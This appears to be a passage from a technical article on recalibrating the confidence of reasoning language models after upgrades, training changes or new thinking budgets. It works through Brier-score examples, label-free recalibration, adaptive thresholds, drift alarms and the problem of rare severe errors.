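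Suppose a model answers 100 questions at a high budget. It correctly answers 63 of the 70 questions with short traces and 12 of the 30 with long traces, for an accuracy of 75%. At a low budget, the 30 long traces run out of tokens and return nothing. If an analyst drops the missing answers, the measured accuracy is 63 out of 70, or 90%. A correction fitted on those 70 answers would then give about 90% confidence on average at the high budget, where 75% of answers are right.

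DeepSeek's reasoning model failed to answer 89% of Hobor and colleagues' questions at low effort. Cut-off answers are also more common on some tests than others. Olmo-3-Think-7B reached its 32,768-token limit in 11.4% of its AIME samples but in about 1% of its GPQA-Diamond samples. Althoubi therefore recommends reporting the share of cut-off and missing answers separately for each set of questions.

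Training that shortens traces causes a different error. Suppose a new version reasons in half as many tokens and is as accurate as before. If the correction still uses the old typical length, every trace looks unusually short, and confidence in the worked case wrongly rises from 84% to 88%. Updating the typical length fixes this error and requires no graded answers. The weight on length may also need to change. In the versions of Qwen3-8B adapted for shorter reasoning in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, wrong answers still tended to have longer traces, so at least the direction of the relationship can stay the same.

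Thinking length would also be a weaker signal if models wrote down less of their reasoning, because the token count would exclude the unwritten part.

### Why a finer correction can do more harm

A correction that depends on length and agreement has more fitted numbers than a single map for all answers, and each can go out of date. In the earlier example, accuracy is 92% on short traces and 68% on long ones. A conditional correction returns those two figures, while a pooled correction returns 80% for every answer. The table shows their Brier scores if the accuracy gap between short and long traces changes after an upgrade but overall accuracy stays at 80%.

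| Accuracy after the upgrade, short and long traces | Brier score, pooled | Brier score, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| 92% and 68% (no change) | 0.160 | 0.146 |
| 86% and 74% | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 80% and 80% | 0.160 | 0.174 |
| 74% and 86% | 0.160 | 0.189 |

The old conditional correction remains better than the pooled one as long as more than half of the original difference between groups remains. Let *g* be each group's distance from the average when the analyst fitted the correction (12 points here), and *g′* the distance after the change. The pooled correction adds *g′*² to the lowest achievable Brier score, and the conditional one adds (*g* − *g′*)², which is smaller when *g′* is greater than *g*/2. A change in overall accuracy adds the same amount to both, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

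An analyst who expects changes can therefore use a smaller adjustment than the one estimated from the data. With 86% and 74% instead of 92% and 68%, the conditional correction would beat the pooled one as long as more than a quarter of the original difference remained. However, the gain would be smaller if nothing changed.

Refitting a finer correction also takes more data. *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026) notes that training a separate neural network for each lead time leaves each network about a twentieth of the data. *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019) found that fitting rain forecasts only on data from the same season, though preferable in principle, made them worse overall because the sample was smaller.

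A finer correction needs more data when the real differences in accuracy between groups are smaller. Suppose overall accuracy is 80%, and an analyst sorts new graded answers into nine equal groups, with three levels of length and three of agreement, then uses each group's accuracy as the corrected confidence. If accuracy varies between groups with a standard deviation of 12 points, this gives a better expected Brier score than one overall average once there are more than about 80 graded questions in total. If the standard deviation is 4 points, it takes about 790. With fewer questions, chance errors in the nine averages outweigh the real differences between groups.

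### What each remedy assumes

No single remedy covers every change, and each relies on something that an upgrade could also upset.

| Remedy | What it can handle | New grading | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun a fixed question set | New version, training or budget | Little, if answers are easy to check | The set resembles the questions in use |
| Recalibrate without labels | New version or training | None | A reference model is well calibrated |
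| Adapt after each outcome | Any lasting change | Continuous | Outcomes arrive soon |
| Monitor length and agreement | Changes that shift these signals | Only after an alarm | A harmful change is visible in the signals |
| Use a pooled map | Changed effect of length or agreement | Little | Overall accuracy is similar |
| Send answers to people | Any change | Every answer | Enough reviewers are available |

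A fixed question set is the closest equivalent to reforecasts. The analyst keeps a few hundred questions with known answers, runs each new model version on them at every thinking budget in use, and refits the correction before relying on it. At the Gemini 4 Neon price given earlier, 400 questions with six samples each would cost about $15,500 for one effort level. Fewer samples or cheaper questions would reduce the cost, but the correction should be fitted with the same number of samples per question as the deployed system uses.

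The test set gives no information about kinds of questions it leaves out, so new uses of the model need new graded questions. If the test questions leak into the training data, a new version of the model would do better on them than on fresh questions, and the correction would make it overconfident. Adding some new questions for each version would help reveal this.

Results from older versions can still help, because the analyst can start from the old weights and move them towards the new data, as in the shrinkage formula in the previous section. Lang and colleagues' results support keeping old data in most cases but also show the risk of adapting too slowly. One of their methods started each day from the previous day's coefficients and adjusted them by only one step. It did worse than the ordinary 40-day window at the mountain stations, even before the upgrade.

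### Recalibrating without graded answers

A correction doesn't always need new labels. A model is often better calibrated before instruction tuning than after it, and *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to correct the tuned model. The method, DACA, adjusts the tuned model's temperature until its probabilities match those of a pre-trained model on the same questions.

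DACA uses only questions on which the two models choose the same option. Suppose they disagree on a question with four options, and the pre-trained model gives 20% to the tuned model's choice. Because the pre-trained model chose a different option, that 20% is weak evidence of whether the tuned model is right. Including the question would also distort the fit. Since 20% is below an even split of 25%, the best-fitting temperature is infinite, which would spread confidence equally over all four options. A few such questions can make the tuned model badly underconfident.

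On a broad multiple-choice exam, DACA reduced the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7 points to 8.6, while ordinary temperature scaling on a small set of graded answers reached 9.7. The reference model can come from another developer. With the pre-trained Gemma-3-12B as its reference, DACA cut GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 21.2 points to 7.0. Less well-calibrated references gave slightly worse results.

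A drawback of leaving out disagreements is that the remaining questions may be easier than the ones removed. In a follow-up, *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that DACA lowered the ECE of Gemma-3-27B only from 23.8 points to 16.8. Their newer method, which also compares how the two models' predictions develop from layer to layer, lowered it to 5.2. But it needs the internal states of both models, which users of closed models can't get.

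These methods are a weak substitute for grading in reasoning models. Both take confidence mainly from the probability of an option letter as the next token. That probability is often unavailable from closed reasoning models, and it is close to 1 after a long trace. The reference model's calibration also may not hold for step-by-step reasoning, and we can't tell from a single temperature whether the effect of length or agreement has changed. Binary agreement calibration, described earlier, doesn't need a reference model, but it can't detect a new version that repeats the same wrong answers.

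### Adapting as outcomes arrive

A user who learns which answers were right can keep adjusting the correction. Asch and colleagues used this approach, called adaptive conformal prediction, to adjust the ranges of weather ensembles. The same idea can set how much confidence an answer needs before a user accepts it without checking.

Suppose the target is a 2% error rate among accepted answers. The user raises the threshold by 0.98 points after each wrong accepted answer and lowers it by 0.02 points after each right one. One error raises the threshold as much as 49 right answers lower it, so it settles where 2% of accepted answers are wrong. If an upgrade raises the error rate to 6%, the threshold climbs by about 4 points over the next 100 graded answers, or somewhat less if errors become rarer as it climbs.

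Users don't normally check accepted answers, so they have to audit some at random to learn the error rate. With a 5% audit, getting 100 graded answers requires 2,000 accepted ones, and more than 100 errors could go through before the threshold has fully adjusted. The method also controls only the average error rate, which could be 2% overall with 1% on easy questions and 10% on a small group of hard ones.

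How quickly to adjust depends on the kind of change. In forecasts of electricity data, *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) found that no single rate of discounting old data was best throughout. During a lockdown, the best correction relied much more heavily on recent data than at other times. The paper therefore ran several corrections that discounted old data at different rates, and gave more weight to those that had recently done well.

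Corrections should be updated in smaller steps when outcomes arrive late. *Training on the Future* (2026), which tested adaptive corrections to time-series forecasts, found that the best learning rate was lower when outcomes took longer to arrive. Choosing a model by its uncorrected score can also lead to the wrong choice. On one of the paper's datasets, the forecasting model with the lower error before correction had the higher error afterwards.

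### Alarms and fallbacks

An analyst can also use length and agreement to detect a change before anyone has graded an answer. The analyst records the typical length and average agreement when fitting the correction, then compares them with each week's figures. If the logarithm of length has a standard deviation of 0.8 and the model answers 1,000 questions a week, the weekly average of that logarithm has a standard error of 0.025. A 10% rise in typical length raises the average by 0.095, almost four standard errors, so the analyst would notice it within a week.

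An alarm means that something changed, but the correction may still be sound. If users ask harder questions, traces get longer and the correction lowers confidence, as it should. Missing a harmful change is more dangerous than a false alarm. A new version could make more errors without triggering an alarm if its trace lengths and sample agreement stay the same. Higher agreement isn't reassuring either, as GPT-4.1's confident errors on GPQA show. An alarm should therefore lead to grading, and the fixed question set is still needed when there is no alarm.

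Until the new grades are in, the user can use a pooled map, which doesn't depend on how length or agreement relates to error. This helps if an upgrade changed those relationships but left overall accuracy about the same. If overall accuracy may have fallen too, it is safer to lower all confidence figures or have people check more answers. Where an error would cause a large loss, the cost-loss rule favours checking every answer until the analyst has tested the new version.

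### Rare and severe errors

The errors that matter most may be too rare to refit on. Hamill gives the example of a forecast for 50 mm of rain. The errors in last week's forecast of 1 mm are little help in correcting it, so the service needs past forecasts of similarly heavy rain. This makes reforecasts especially valuable, and for rare events they have often improved skill as much as shortening the lead time by several days would.

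Suppose a language model makes a severe error on one question in 1,000, such as recommending a dangerous dose of a drug. On a fixed set of 400 ordinary questions, it will make no such error 67% of the time. If a new version doubles the rate, it will still make none 45% of the time, so a test with no severe errors hardly distinguishes the two versions. An analyst would need to grade 10,000 answers to see about ten severe errors at the original rate.

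An analyst can collect more cases by choosing questions on which severe errors are likely. The analyst can then test whether a new version fails more often than the old one on these questions, but can't estimate the chance of a severe error in ordinary use without also knowing how often such questions come up. When a decision depends on errors this rare, there is too little data to refit the correction reliably, so people need to check the answers whatever the corrected confidence is.
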